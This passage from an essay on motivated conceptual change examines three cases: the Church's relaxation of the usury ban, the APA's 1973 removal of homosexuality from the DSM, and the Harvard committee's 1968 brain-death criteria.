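3. He sells the merchant what remains of the uncertain profit, worth about 70 florins, for a guaranteed 50.

At the end of the year the merchant owes him 1,050 florins, whether the business did well or badly. A loan at 5% would have the same result. Defenders could say that three fair bargains between willing people do not add up to an unfair one. But a partner was entitled to a profit because he shared the risks of the business, and the second agreement removes nearly all of that risk.

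### Eck and the Fugger bank

The German theologian Johann Eck, now better known as an opponent of Luther, defended 5% contracts in public debates at Augsburg in 1514 and Bologna in 1515, as HET Website's *Johann Maier von Eck* records. Jacob Fugger, one of the richest bankers in Europe, lived in Augsburg and promised his depositors 5%. If theologians condemned such contracts, Fugger would lose much of the money he had to lend.

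Diplomatizzando's *O homem mais rico do mundo Jacob Fugger* (2015) quotes a popular account of Fugger's life in which competitors in Nuremberg attacked moneylending to cut off his funds. With Fugger's support, the Augsburg schoolmaster Sebastian Ilsung then wrote a defence of the 5% contract. In this account, Fugger noticed Eck only after Eck repeated Ilsung's arguments in a university lecture. The Fugger family later became Eck's patrons.

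If this is right, Fugger's patronage can't explain why Eck first took up the argument. But Eck was repeating the case of a man Fugger had supported, so he did not come to it independently of the bank. Eck's opponents were no more disinterested, at least in Nuremberg.

Ilsung argued that the contract was valid if the lender, like the borrower, risked bankruptcy. That is a weak condition, because anyone who lends money may lose it if the borrower fails. Niepelt's *Jacob Fugger* reports a 1515 definition of usury with a similar weakness: profit "acquired without labour, cost or risk". It also repeats the claim that Fugger persuaded Pope Leo X to adopt this definition, but the evidence is thin, since the claim comes from a magazine's report on a book about Fugger. Still, if the ordinary risk of default counted as risk, hardly any loan would have been usurious.

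### From *Vix pervenit* to the replies of the 1830s

Theologians or popes rejected several convenient definitions of usury, according to *From Leviticus to Political Economy*, a chapter from an older history that is hostile to the Church. In the seventeenth century some French writers proposed that usury meant only oppressive interest, and the theologians of the Sorbonne answered that it meant any interest at all. The Church also condemned the claim that usury was interest above the legal rate, and Pope Innocent XI condemned the claim that it was interest a lender demanded as a right rather than as a favour.

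In 1745 a dispute over a contract in Italy led Pope Benedict XIV to consult a group of cardinals, theologians and lawyers, whom he told to judge without partiality or greed. They were unanimous, although he had chosen them himself and they discussed the question together. Benedict then issued *Vix pervenit*, an encyclical to the Italian bishops, which restated the old rule that any gain from the loan itself is usury, even if the rate is low, the borrower is rich or he will use the money profitably. This was firm, given that the pope's friend Scipio Maffei, according to Catholic Online, wrote a celebrated treatise defending moderate interest.

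The encyclical also confirmed that a lender may have some other just title, and that people may earn an honest income from contracts that are not loans. But Benedict XIV warned that it was rash and wrong to suppose that such a title is always and everywhere available. Lenders had to find out whether they had one. He also rejected the view that, because money lent to others usually earned something, the question of usury had become a matter of names. The encyclical did not rule on the contract that had started the dispute.

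Within a century the Church no longer required lenders to find out whether they had suffered a loss or given up a profit by lending. Burke dates the changes in confessors' practice to the years between 1822 and 1836. A Catholic Church collection, *Sanctae apostolicae sedis responsa circa lucrum ex mutuo*, contains Rome's replies on the subject up to February 1833, which allowed priests to absolve people who took interest. According to Catholic Answers' *Interest Monetary*, a lender could now charge moderate interest without anyone asking about losses or forgone profits. Rome issued no new doctrine, and Catholic Answers says only that Rome "admits practically" that interest is lawful. In July 1836 the Holy Office, the Roman department responsible for doctrine, even declared that *Vix pervenit* applied to the whole Church, which extended the old rule to all Catholics at about the time Rome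 stopped asking lenders to show that they had met its conditions.

### Two readings of the change

On one reading, the principle survived and money changed. The moral theologian Germain Grisez wrote that the earlier teaching remains true but that money "no longer is what it once was" (quoted in Catholic Monitor's *Usury and the Love of Money*, 2019). Suppose the rule has always been that a lender may recover what the loan costs him. If his 1,000 florins would otherwise have stayed in a chest, the loan costs him nothing and he may charge no interest. If he could have invested them safely at 4%, it costs him 40 florins a year, which he may charge. The rule gives different answers because the facts differ, even though nobody has revised the concept. *Usury and Interest* (Advent, 2024) defends a version of this reading, in which later followers of Thomas Aquinas developed the idea of forgone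 profit into a general right to charge interest, given the right intention.

On the other reading, the Church kept the wording of the ban but removed its substance to suit lenders. Some nineteenth-century Catholics came close to saying so. In *La question economique*, a book on lending, the French priest Morel pointed out that the documents permitting the new conduct showed how far it had moved from that of earlier generations. According to a Catholic Encyclopedia extract reproduced in Shariah Finance (2013), Morel and a few others thought Rome was merely tolerating an evil for fear of worse ones. The encyclopedia argues against them that only the economy had changed, and cites the Holy See's own lending at interest as proof that interest is acceptable. But that lending also means the Church had become one of the lenders who gained from the change.

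Noonan's position is between the two. He grants that the old rule, read narrowly, still stands, since no one may profit from a loan without a just title. But in practice the rule has disappeared, because everyone now assumes the title exists. He attributes this to Europe's shift to a commercial economy and to a change in theologians' reasoning, not to greed. Theologians listened to otherwise decent Christians who worked as bankers, and began to analyse the lender's position instead of the loan.

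Most of Newman's notes fit both readings.

| Note | If the principle survived | If the ban was emptied |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation of type | The rule against profit from the loan itself still stands | The wording stayed after the substance had gone |
| Continuity of principles | Lenders still recover only what lending costs them | Lenders may now profit whether or not lending costs them anything |
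| Power of assimilation | The doctrine absorbed commercial practice | Commercial practice absorbed the doctrine |
| Logical sequence | Each exception follows from the idea of a just title | Each loophole prepared the way for the next |
| Anticipation of the future | Theologians accepted profit forgone by the thirteenth century | The first loophole opened early |
| Conservation of the past | The exceptions protect the duty to lend freely to those in need | The exceptions have pushed that duty aside |
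| Lasting vigour | The new teaching has lasted nearly two centuries | So has the advantage to lenders |

Newman knew that wording can mislead, and gave the example of the emperor Augustus, who kept the offices of the Roman Republic but held the important ones himself. The test of early anticipation helps a little more, because it shows that nobody invented the idea of profit forgone for Fugger's benefit. But Hostiensis had confined the idea to people who were not in the business of lending, so he did not anticipate its use by bankers. The test of lasting vigour does not help, because the ban itself had flourished for four centuries.

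The tests of continuity of principles and conservation of the past do separate the readings. The result of the first depends on how one states the principle, much as the appeal to a concept's function did with "family". "A lender may recover his costs" has survived better than "lend freely, hoping nothing thereby", which medieval popes read as a command of Christ and later theologians as an encouragement. But even if the principle is about costs, a person whose money would have stayed idle still has no right to interest, and since the 1830s nobody has had to ask whether it would have. Practical Distributism's *Our Usurious Economy* (2022) suggests that confessors stopped asking because modern finance made it too hard to separate just interest from unjust. That is a good practical reason for a priest to give people the benefit of the doubt, but it doesn't explain why their right to interest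 would no longer be in doubt.

Conservation of the past counts more clearly against the first reading. Benedict XIV insisted that people must often help their neighbours with a plain loan. Catholic Answers still says charity may require a free loan, but justice never does. Noonan reports that the old prohibitions are now so obsolete that anyone who recites them meets with disbelief. The exception for profit forgone kept its type from Hostiensis onwards but grew until it covered almost everything, which is the kind of corruption Mozley had in mind. In practice, only a rule against immoderate interest remains, which is close to the definition of usury that the Sorbonne had rejected.

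The notes therefore support the claim that the ban was emptied of content, but they don't show that anyone did this to suit lenders. Lenders had wanted to charge interest throughout the four centuries of the ban, so their wishes alone can't explain why it weakened when it did. The growth of commerce made bankers more powerful, and it also meant that lenders more often gave up a profit by lending. The benefit of allowing interest and the justification for it grew together, so they are hard to separate using the historical record.

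### Late verdicts and successful revisions

Noonan dates the real change over usury to the sixteenth century and its formal acknowledgement to the nineteenth. But an Augsburg depositor who wondered in 1514 whether his 5% return was a sin needed an answer at the time. Newman accepted that the notes work in retrospect. He wrote that people develop a doctrine step by step without seeing where they are going, and that its logical character becomes a test only "afterwards".

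Hindsight also makes it easy to find connections. Newman observed that people expect great men to have shown their gifts in boyhood, and that this expectation has led to invented stories. In a long enough record, people can find early signs without inventing them. Suppose 200 theologians wrote about lending, and each had an independent 2% chance of making a remark that would later look like an anticipation of modern banking. The chance that at least one did is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%, so finding such a remark is almost no evidence that banking was implicit in the doctrine. A historian would need to know how many remarks pointed the other way, but later writers had the least reason to collect those.

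Survival has a similar problem as a test. Failed revisions are mostly forgotten, so the ones we can examine tend to be those that lasted, and they may have lasted for reasons unrelated to their merits. A doctrine can last because it is enforced, for example. Newman noticed that Presbyterians in Scotland had kept their original theology where the law required ministers to subscribe to it, while many elsewhere had drifted away from it.

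A successful revision also changes the people who will judge it. Nearly everyone who now considers whether interest is wrong grew up with savings accounts, and many have one. Their disbelief at the medieval ban is weak evidence against it, because people raised under the ban might have been just as shocked by a savings account. The Catholic reference works that find nothing unjust in moderate interest were written after Rome had begun to allow it.

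One partial remedy is to judge a change by a standard written down before it happened. In *Vix pervenit*, Benedict XIV warned that it would be wrong to assume a just title in every case. The practice that began in the 1830s does badly by that standard, though it does well by those of the reference works. But the older standard is also biased, because Benedict and his advisers had grown up with the ban. Their warning can show that later Catholics departed from it, but not that they were wrong to do so.

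## Interested advocates, and the removal of homosexuality from the list of mental disorders

Lenders gained when the Church relaxed its practice on usury, but we can't tell from the record how far their interests caused the change. The influence of interested advocates is clearer in the case of homosexuality. Gay activists, who stood to gain a great deal, campaigned for American psychiatrists to stop classifying it as a mental disorder, and the psychiatrists would probably not have done so in 1973 without them. The evidence suggests that the activists were also right that homosexuality is not a disorder.

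### From protest to referendum

The American Psychiatric Association (APA) publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), its official list of diagnoses. The first edition, in 1952, listed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance", and the second, in 1968, as a "sexual deviation". *Out of DSM* (Drescher, 2015) attributes both classifications to the influence of psychoanalysts who believed that heterosexuality was the only biological norm and that inadequate parenting made people avoid the other sex. Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, had thought that homosexuality came from arrested development, but denied that it was an illness.

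Activists disrupted the APA's annual meetings in 1970 and 1971. One of their targets in 1970, according to *The weight of harm*, was a talk on aversive conditioning, a treatment that tries to remove a desire by pairing it with something unpleasant. Before the 1971 meeting, a psychiatrist named Robinson warned the programme committee chair, John Ewing, that activists might disrupt the whole event unless he gave them a panel. According to Bayer's *Homosexuality and American Psychiatry* (1987), Ewing noted that the request was coercive and quickly agreed to it. Two activists, Frank Kameny and Barbara Gittings, used the panel to explain how the diagnosis stigmatised people. They returned in 1972 with John Fryer, a gay psychiatrist who appeared in disguise as "Dr. H Anonymous" because he feared for his career.

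The psychiatrist Robert Spitzer served on the APA group responsible for the manual. Columbia Magazine's *A Shrink Walks into a Gay Tiki Bar…* quotes him as saying that he, like most of his colleagues, had taken for granted that homosexuality was a very severe illness. He then attended a secret meeting of gay psychiatrists. *The removal of pluto from the class of planets and homosexuality* (Zachar and Kendler, 2012) reports that he came to see them as underdogs and decided he wanted to help.

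The American Psychiatric Association's *Homosexuality and Sexual Orientation Disturbance* (1973) reproduces the rationale Spitzer set out in June 1973. He proposed that a condition is a psychiatric disorder only if it regularly causes distress or goes with a general impairment in social functioning. Many homosexual people were satisfied with their orientation and functioned well, so homosexuality by itself did not qualify. Some psychiatrists considered it a disorder because they thought it fell short of the best way to function. Spitzer answered that by this standard the manual should also list celibacy, vegetarianism and racism. He added that removing homosexuality from the list would not mean calling it normal, or as valuable as heterosexuality.

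Drescher writes that the APA's nomenclature committee then agreed with Spitzer, but Zachar and Kendler write that Spitzer expected to lose there and took his proposal to three other committees instead. The trustees approved the proposal on 15 December 1973. Time's *The Sexes An Instant Cure* reports 13 votes in favour and two abstentions, with four trustees absent.

The psychoanalysts Charles Socarides and Irving Bieber then forced a referendum of the APA's members with a petition that 234 people signed. The APA Foundation's *APA official ballot for amendments referendum* records 5,854 votes for the trustees' decision, 3,810 against and 367 abstentions, so about 58% of those who returned a ballot upheld it. *8 Psychiatrists Are Seeking New Vote on Homosexuality as Mental Illness* (Kihss, 1974) puts the number of eligible voters at 17,910, which makes the turnout 56%, although opponents later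 claimed that only a quarter of eligible members had voted.

The manual still had a diagnosis for some gay people, "sexual orientation disturbance", which covered those who were disturbed by their attraction to the same sex or wished to change it. It did not cover heterosexuals who were equally unhappy with their orientation. The third edition replaced it in 1980 with a similar diagnosis, "ego-dystonic homosexuality". Critics asked whether short people who disliked their height were mentally ill too, and the APA dropped the diagnosis in 1987. The World Health Organization removed homosexuality from its own classification of diseases in 1990.

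### What Evelyn Hooker's judges could not do

Some of the best evidence was already sixteen years old when the trustees voted. In 1955 the Group for the Advancement of Psychiatry, an American professional body, had stated that persistent homosexual behaviour in an adult is a symptom of a severe emotional disorder. The psychologist Evelyn Hooker noticed that few clinicians had examined homosexual people who were not patients, prisoners or in military detention. *The Adjustment of the Male Overt Homosexual* (Hooker, 1957) compared 30 homosexual men with 30 heterosexual men, matched in pairs for age, IQ and education.

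All the men took the Rorschach test, in which people describe what they see in inkblots. Many clinicians at the time thought it the best method of assessing personality, and some used it to diagnose homosexuality. Hooker removed all identifying information except age from the records, shuffled them, and gave them to two Rorschach experts. Working separately, the experts rated each man's adjustment from 1 (superior) to 5 (maladjusted), with 3 as average. A third expert rated the men on two tests in which they made up stories about pictures.

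| Test and judge | Homosexual men rated 3 or better, out of 30 | Heterosexual men rated 3 or better, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Rorschach, judge A | 22 | 23 |
| Rorschach, judge B | 22 | 19 |
| Picture stories, third judge | 24 | 26 |

Hooker then showed the two Rorschach judges the records in matched pairs and asked them to pick out the homosexual man in each. Judge A was right in 17 of the 30 pairs and judge B in 18. Coin tosses would get 15 right on average, and would match or beat judge B about 18% of the time. The judges complained that some pairs contained no clues and that they had to guess. As experts in the test, they had a professional reason to want to succeed, which makes their failure more convincing.

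As with the flood-prone houses, we can measure how much knowing a man's sexual orientation reduces the expected squared error in predicting his rating. Judge A rated 45 of the 60 men as average or better, so a reader who knew nothing else about a man should have put his chance of such a rating at 75%, with an error of 0.1875. Knowing his sexual orientation would have reduced the error only to 0.1872. On judge B's ratings, the error falls slightly more, from 0.2164 to 0.2139, but that is because the homosexual men did better than the heterosexual men.

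Hooker recruited the homosexual men through the Mattachine Society, an early gay organisation whose members also persuaded their friends to take part, so the sample was far from random. EBSCO's *Evelyn Hooker Debunks Beliefs That Homosexuality is a "Sickness"* reports the criticism that men in such organisations were probably better adjusted than others. Hooker also excluded anyone in therapy, and five men from each study group who seemed considerably disturbed. We therefore can't infer from her figures how common disturbance was among homosexual men in general, or anything about women.

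The tests are another weakness. The two Rorschach judges gave the same rating to only 19 of the 60 men, so the ratings were rough and might have missed a real difference. The third judge was not fully blind, because most of the homosexual men told at least one openly homosexual story. Hooker also acknowledged that any pathology might be confined to erotic situations, where none of these tests would reveal it.

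But Hooker was testing a claim about all homosexual men. To refute it, she wrote, "All we need is a single case". A sample of unusually well-adjusted men is enough for that, provided the tests can recognise good adjustment. Her study was less suited to showing that homosexual men were as healthy on average as other men, although people have often cited it for that.

The other research that activists brought to the APA's attention was less relevant. The biologist Alfred Kinsey had found homosexual behaviour to be much more common than psychiatrists believed, and Clellan Ford and Frank Beach had found it in many cultures and in other animals. These findings counted against the idea that homosexuality was a rare aberration, but they did not show that it wasn't a disorder, because disorders can be common, as tooth decay is, and can occur in other animals.

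Later evidence is more mixed than Hooker's supporters sometimes suggest. Florida Tech's *168 Gay & Straight* says that subsequent research has found gay people to be as well adjusted as heterosexuals, but the review *Sexual orientation and gender identity* describes higher rates of distress among lesbian, gay and bisexual people, which it links to discrimination and minority status. Even if the review is right, a difference in average distress would not support the old claim that homosexuality is always pathological.

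### A vote under pressure

Socarides called the trustees' ruling "the medical hoax of the century". His side had good reasons to object to how the APA reached it. Activists had obtained their first panel through a threat. Before the referendum, the APA's leaders signed a letter urging members to uphold the decision, and Kihss reports that the National Gay Task Force had conceived and paid for the letter. Eight psychiatrists demanded a new vote for that reason. Members who thought the letter was the leaders' own idea would have given it too much weight.

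The critics' most serious objection is that Spitzer formulated his definition of a disorder while deciding what to do about one diagnosis, after he had met the people it affected and come to sympathise with them. Psychiatrists had used the manual for two decades without such a definition. By his own account, almost every other disorder in the manual met his definition, but homosexuality did not. He also listed among the benefits of his proposal that it would remove an excuse for denying people their civil rights. That was a good reason to want the change, but it has no bearing on whether something is a disorder.

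The APA also did not apply the rule consistently. Spitzer conceded in his rationale that some other sexual deviations, such as mild voyeurism, might not meet it either, yet voyeurism and fetishism stayed in the manual. In a footnote to the revised printing, the APA admitted that the general definition of sexual deviations no longer fitted the thinking behind the change. If the rule had been the real reason for removing homosexuality, we would expect the APA to have removed other diagnoses too.

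The complaint about pressure is weaker than the one about the definition. The 1971 threat won activists a hearing, but most of the argument took place over the next two years in journals, committees and a symposium where both sides spoke. Members then voted by post, so nobody could disrupt the vote. Drescher also points out that those who later objected to deciding science by a vote were often on the side that had asked for the vote.

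### Who gained from the old classification

The defenders of the diagnosis also had interests. They complained that the nomenclature committee included no specialists in homosexuality. Zachar and Kendler reply that many of the specialists were invested in the category and did not want to see their field disappear. Some also sold treatment for homosexuality. Drescher writes that colleagues widely accepted the cures that Bieber and Socarides claimed, although nobody had properly verified them. *The Quarterly Journal of The Homosexual Community Counseling Center* objected at the time that even the replacement diagnosis would lead people to spend large sums trying to change. A gay counselling centre had an interest in making that objection, but those who provided the treatment would still have a financial interest in the diagnosis.

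People can benefit from keeping an old concept without having to propose anything, so their interest in it is easy to overlook. An older example is drapetomania, the supposed disorder that made slaves run away. Slave owners could use the diagnosis to treat a wish for freedom as a symptom, and critics of psychiatry cited it in the years before 1973.

The old classification also rested on a poor sample. Psychiatrists mostly met homosexual people who had sought treatment or been sent by courts and families, so they found them troubled. They found their heterosexual patients troubled too, but didn't conclude that heterosexuality was a disorder. The research had the same limitation. According to EBSCO, Bieber sent questionnaires to 77 psychiatrists in the late 1950s. Their answers could describe only patients, and the psychiatrists knew which patients were homosexual. Hooker's sample was selective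 in the other direction, but her Rorschach judges didn't know whose record they were reading.

### Payoff, agreement and history

The proposal to remove homosexuality from the list clearly depended on people who stood to gain from it. Hooker published in 1957, and American psychiatry mostly ignored her work until activists forced psychiatrists to consider it. Had nobody gained from the change, the evidence might have gone unread for much longer. Because the activists stood to gain, their support is not evidence for their claim, but their interest doesn't make the claim false. The same reasoning applies to the psychoanalysts' opposition.

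It is harder to say whether people would have accepted the revision if it had brought them no benefit. Most of the psychiatrists who voted had little to gain personally, but some may have wanted to end an injustice, or just the protests. Psychiatrists' later use of Spitzer's rule for other conditions is better evidence. Wakefield (2014) describes how early criteria for one disorder of repetitive movement covered harmless habits, such as rocking oneself to sleep, as well as head-banging. Psychiatrists later changed the criteria to exclude the harmless habits. The fourth and fifth editions of the manual also required significant distress or impairment for many diagnoses. Gay activists gained nothing from these changes, so the rule had uses beyond the case that prompted it.

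Agreement among disinterested people is weaker evidence than the number of votes suggests. The 5,854 members who upheld the decision had read the same journals and received the same letter, so they were likely to share the same errors. The World Health Organization made its decision outside the United States, but it did so seventeen years later and already knew of the American decision. The findings of Hooker's three judges are better evidence, despite the small number of judges. They knew some of the records came from homosexual men, but the two who assessed the Rorschach tests worked separately and could not deliberately favour either group.

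The historical tests of continuity give mixed results. The classification was old, and the New York Times, covering the referendum, reported that the association had held its position for nearly 100 years. But Spitzer's rule left nearly all the other diagnoses in place, and Freud had anticipated part of Spitzer's argument by pointing to homosexual people who functioned perfectly well.

The revision has also lasted, though people who grew up after it are poor judges of whether it was right. The later need to correct its rationale is more telling. Under Spitzer's rule, distress alone was enough for a disorder, so the rule supported the replacement diagnosis for people unhappy with their orientation. By 1987 psychiatrists had concluded that this unhappiness was not a disorder either. They went further in the direction of the 1973 change than Spitzer's rule allowed, which is hard to explain if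 the rule had only been an excuse for giving activists what they wanted.

### Disorder as harmful dysfunction

Spitzer's rule looks at the effects of a condition and ignores its cause. Wakefield thinks a definition of disorder needs both. On this account, a disorder is a harmful dysfunction, which means that two things must be true:

1. Some part of the body or mind fails to do what natural selection designed it to do.
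2. The failure harms the person, by the standards of the society they live in.

The first condition, dysfunction, is factual, and the second, harm, contains a value judgment. Wakefield's example of a dysfunction without harm is situs inversus, in which the heart and other organs lie on the opposite side from usual. The mechanism that positions organs in the embryo has failed, but in uncomplicated cases the organs work well, and doctors do not usually call situs inversus a disorder.

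The philosopher Christopher Boorse defends the rival view that disease is biological dysfunction, whether or not it does any harm. Boorse (2024) lists conditions that medical books classify as diseases but describe as harmless, including many common warts. Wakefield had mentioned having a small red spot on the abdomen, a benign growth of blood vessels, and said nobody would seriously consider it a disorder. Boorse replied that dermatology textbooks classify it as one. He seems to be right about how doctors use the word. But a psychiatric diagnosis often affects whether a person receives treatment or keeps a job, so there is more reason to require harm in psychiatry than in dermatology.

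Wakefield and Boorse also disagree about the 1973 removal. Wakefield accepts some of Boorse's criticisms of Spitzer, who counted the pain of social disapproval as harm for other sexual deviations but not for homosexuality. But Wakefield still finds Spitzer's basic argument coherent. Spitzer never decided whether a dysfunction causes homosexuality. He thought that because contraception was widespread and the world overpopulated, people valued sexual love mainly for the mutual satisfaction it gives, and that gay people could have this as fully as anyone if society let them. He therefore saw no harm that would make homosexuality a disorder, even if a dysfunction caused it.

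Boorse denies that the harm test lets psychiatry avoid that question. Spitzer's argument is valid on Wakefield's definition, because a disorder requires both dysfunction and harm, and Spitzer denies the harm. But his premise depends on what counts as harm. Someone who considers it a serious loss that two men cannot conceive a child together will not accept it, and will want to know whether something has gone wrong in development.

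### What prediction can settle

Part of this dispute can be tested for predictive gain. The old diagnosis implied that a homosexual person was likely to be disturbed and unreliable, and employers and officials relied on that implication. When the American Psychiatric Association dropped the diagnosis, it also adopted its *Position Statement on Homosexuality and Civil Rights* (1973), which denied that homosexuality implied any impairment in judgment, stability or reliability. Whether it does is a factual question, and Hooker's results, despite their limits, count against the old view.

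The test is harder to apply here than it was to Pluto, because a diagnosis can change the people it describes, while Pluto is the same whatever astronomers call it. One of Hooker's homosexual subjects had taught at a college for years until the police caught him with another man in circumstances they thought suspicious, and he lost his career within minutes. The two Rorschach judges had given him ratings of 1 and 2. If he had become depressed afterwards, a careless researcher could have counted him as evidence that homosexuality makes people ill. A fair test of the old diagnosis has to separate any distress caused by homosexuality itself from distress caused by how others treat homosexual people.

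Suppose researchers managed this, and two psychiatrists agreed on every prediction about a particular gay man. They expect him to keep his job and his friends, to love his partner, and never to father a child. They could still disagree about whether his childlessness is a harm, and no further prediction would settle it. Spitzer came close to saying this in the abstract of his 1981 article *The diagnostic status of homosexuality in DSM-III*, which says that the issue is a value judgment about heterosexuality.

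Wakefield accepts such judgments as unavoidable when analysing a practical activity like medicine. A concept that includes one can't be tested by prediction alone, but we can still check whether people apply the judgment consistently. A psychiatrist who thinks childlessness makes homosexuality a disorder should also consider a married couple disordered if they decide against having children. Spitzer's example of celibacy makes much the same point. Anyone on Spitzer's side who supported removing homosexuality because contented people are not ill also had to explain why the manual still classed contented fetishists as ill.

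## How neurological criteria for death were adopted, and why

Neurological criteria for death are the rules by which doctors declare a person dead when the brain has permanently stopped working but machines maintain breathing and circulation. A committee at Harvard Medical School proposed such rules in August 1968, eight months after the first heart transplant. Critics soon suspected that the committee had called these patients dead so that surgeons could take their organs, and historians still disagree about whether they were right. By contrast, everyone agrees that gay activists campaigned to change psychiatry's list of disorders and gained from the change.

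### What ventilators changed

Before ventilators, doctors rarely had to decide whether death depended on the heart or the brain. When the heart stopped, the brain lost all function within minutes, and when the brain stopped functioning, so did breathing and soon the heart. A ventilator moves air into the lungs without any signal from the brain, so the heart can keep getting oxygen and beating after the brain stops functioning. *History of brain death as death* (De Georgia, 2014) dates the first mass-produced ventilator to 1955. Hospitals then had more and more patients who were warm and had a pulse but never responded to anything or took a breath unaided.

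As with "mother", the established use of "dead" did not settle whether the word applied to these patients. Doctors in the 1950s reported similar findings but drew different conclusions. In 1954 Robert Schwab, a neurologist at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, examined a patient with a massive brain haemorrhage who had no reflexes, no breathing and no electrical activity on an electroencephalogram (EEG). Schwab and his colleagues considered the patient dead despite the heartbeat, and turned off the ventilator. In 1959 the French neurologists Wertheimer and Jouvet called the same condition the death of the nervous system. But Mollaret and Goulon, who, according to the neurologist Wijdicks, described 23 such patients that year, preferred the term *coma dépassé*, "beyond coma". They doubted that doctors had the right to stop treatment on the basis of criteria that were supposed to mark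 the boundary between life and death. Nobody had yet taken organs from such a patient, so this disagreement had nothing to do with transplantation.

Anaesthetists had put the problem to Pope Pius XII in 1957. He answered that doctors need not continue extraordinary treatment in a hopeless case, and that determining the moment of death was a matter for medicine, not the Church. A doctor who wanted to turn off a ventilator could therefore argue either that the patient was dead or that the patient was alive but need not be kept on it. The second argument was hard to make under American law because, as Clinton (2025) points out in *Defining Death Anew*, there was no consistently accepted way to withdraw such treatment from a living patient until the case of Karen Ann Quinlan in 1976.

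### What the Harvard committee proposed

The committee had thirteen members. Its chair, Henry Beecher, was an anaesthetist at Massachusetts General Hospital who had caused an uproar in 1966 by exposing unethical experiments on patients. The members included Schwab, two other neurologists, a neurosurgeon, a lawyer, a historian and a theologian. Two more members, Joseph Murray and the kidney specialist John Merrill, worked in transplantation. Murray had performed the first successful kidney transplant, and Merrill had worked on it with him.

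They published their proposal as Harvard Medical School's *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968). A patient in irreversible coma shows four signs:

- The patient is unaware of everything and does not respond even to intense pain.
- The patient does not move or breathe. Doctors watch for at least an hour, and turn off the ventilator for three minutes to see whether the patient tries to take a breath.
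- The patient has no reflexes. The pupils stay wide in bright light, for instance, and the eyes do not move when a doctor runs ice water into the ears.
- The EEG is flat. The committee regarded this as valuable confirmation but let doctors do without it where they had no machine.

Doctors had to repeat all the tests at least 24 hours later. They also had to rule out a body temperature below 32.2°C and drugs such as barbiturates, either of which can imitate a permanent loss of function. De Georgia describes a later American study that shows why ruling out drugs mattered. Of 187 patients who were comatose, could not breathe and had a flat EEG, 185 later suffered cardiac arrest, and the two survivors had drug intoxication.

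The committee wanted doctors to declare the patient dead before turning off the ventilator. It gave an openly legal reason, which was that doctors would otherwise be turning off the ventilator on someone the law still counted as alive. It also advised that the doctors who declared the death should take no part in a later transplant, to avoid "any appearance of self-interest". It thought no new statute was needed, because courts treated death as a question of fact on which doctors were the experts. This was optimistic, because in a 1958 case the committee cited, the Supreme Court of Arkansas had held that a person who is breathing, though unconscious, is not dead, and had refused to hear evidence to the contrary.

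Harvard Medical School gave two reasons for needing a new definition. First, permanent loss of intellect placed a great burden on patients, their families, their hospitals and the people waiting for their beds. Second, "obsolete criteria" for death could cause controversy when doctors obtained organs for transplantation. These reasons explain why a new definition would be useful, but they do not show that the patients are dead.

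The committee gave very little rationale. It remarked that any organ which no longer functions and never will again is "for all practical purposes dead". But a person whose kidneys are dead in this sense may still be alive, so the committee still had to explain why a dead brain makes a dead person. It came closer when it observed that a stopped heart used to be an accurate enough sign of death because the brain would die within minutes. It could have gone on to argue that the heart had only ever mattered as a sign of what was happening in the brain, but it did not. Robert Truog, a Harvard ethicist interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Death is universal, but sometimes murky*, thinks the committee's members were confident they could identify permanent unconsciousness and only tentative in suggesting that it was death.

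### The dead donor rule

Transplant surgeons follow what ethicists now call the dead donor rule. *Death as the Cessation of an Organism and the Moral Status Alternative* describes the rule as forbidding organ retrieval before the donor's natural death. The rule assures patients that nobody will kill them for their organs, but it also makes transplantation harder, because organs begin to deteriorate as soon as blood stops reaching them.

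Christiaan Barnard faced this difficulty in Cape Town in December 1967, when he performed the first human heart transplant. His donor was a young woman with a fatal head injury. *Reperfusion Strategies in Donation After Circulatory Death Heart Transplantation* describes how the doctors stopped her ventilator, waited for her heart to fail, and then waited five more minutes before the medical examiner pronounced her dead and the surgeons opened her chest. If she had counted as dead while the ventilator was running, the surgeons could have removed her heart while it was still beating.

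So the word "dead" mattered a great deal to transplant surgeons. A diagnosis of "irreversible coma" that left the patient legally alive would not have helped them. The word also mattered in criminal law. In May 1968 NZPA-Reuter's *Heart Donor's Death Raises Legal Problem* reported that two youths in Houston were charged with beating to death Clarence Nicks, whose heart had gone to a transplant patient. Doctors agreed that severe brain damage had killed Nicks, but disagreed about when he had died. If he was still alive when the surgeons took his heart, a defence lawyer could argue that they had killed him.

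In 1968, declaring a patient dead was the safest way for a doctor to stop treating someone who would never wake up. The new criteria therefore freed beds, relieved families and gave doctors legal protection, as well as providing organs. Most of the historical dispute has been about the organs.

### The evidence of the dates

De Georgia denies that transplantation was a principal driving force behind the concept of brain death, and the early dates support this. When Schwab pronounced a patient dead in 1954, transplantation had barely begun. Murray's successful transplant that year used a kidney from a living identical twin. In 1963 Schwab proposed three criteria: no reflexes or movements and fixed, dilated pupils; no breathing; and a flat EEG. He later reported that none of the 90 patients who met these criteria survived, and that autopsies found extensive destruction of brain tissue.

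Machado and colleagues (2007), in *The concept of brain death did not evolve to benefit organ transplants*, trace the idea back to the early 1900s, when doctors described patients whose hearts kept beating after pressure inside the skull had stopped their breathing. By their account, the concept of brain death developed from intensive care, separately from transplantation, which grew out of surgery and drugs that suppress the immune system. The two began to advance together only in the late 1960s.

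De Georgia also relies on a letter that Beecher sent to Robert Ebert, the dean of Harvard Medical School, in September 1967, three months before Barnard's operation. Beecher asked for a meeting about the ethical problems of "the hopelessly unconscious patient" and wrote that efforts to save the dying were producing more and more such people. The historian Gary Belkin found such an increase at Massachusetts General Hospital, which had 66 hopelessly comatose patients in 1954 and 398 in 1964.

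However, this letter is weaker evidence than Schwab's early work, because it preceded only heart transplants, and surgeons had been transplanting kidneys for years. *The first organ transplant from a brain-dead donor* (Machado, 2005) reports that in 1963 the Belgian surgeon Guy Alexandre used criteria much like Harvard's to declare a patient dead and take an organ, which many of his colleagues considered unethical. Alexandre had trained under Murray, and described his criteria at a 1966 London conference that Murray attended. On 30 October 1967, five weeks before Barnard's operation, Beecher wrote to Ebert that the time had come to reconsider the definition of death, and that every major hospital had patients "stacked up" waiting for donors. Murray used the same phrase in a letter to Beecher about kidneys.

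### The evidence of the drafts

The committee's papers contain more about organs than its published report does. When Ebert invited members to join in January 1968, he wrote that many of the ethical problems of transplantation depended on an appropriate definition of death. According to an April draft, merely defining brain death would not advance the cause of transplantation, since surgeons also needed to know when they were authorised to remove an organ. A June draft referred to a great need for the organs of the hopelessly comatose to restore people who were "still salvageable".

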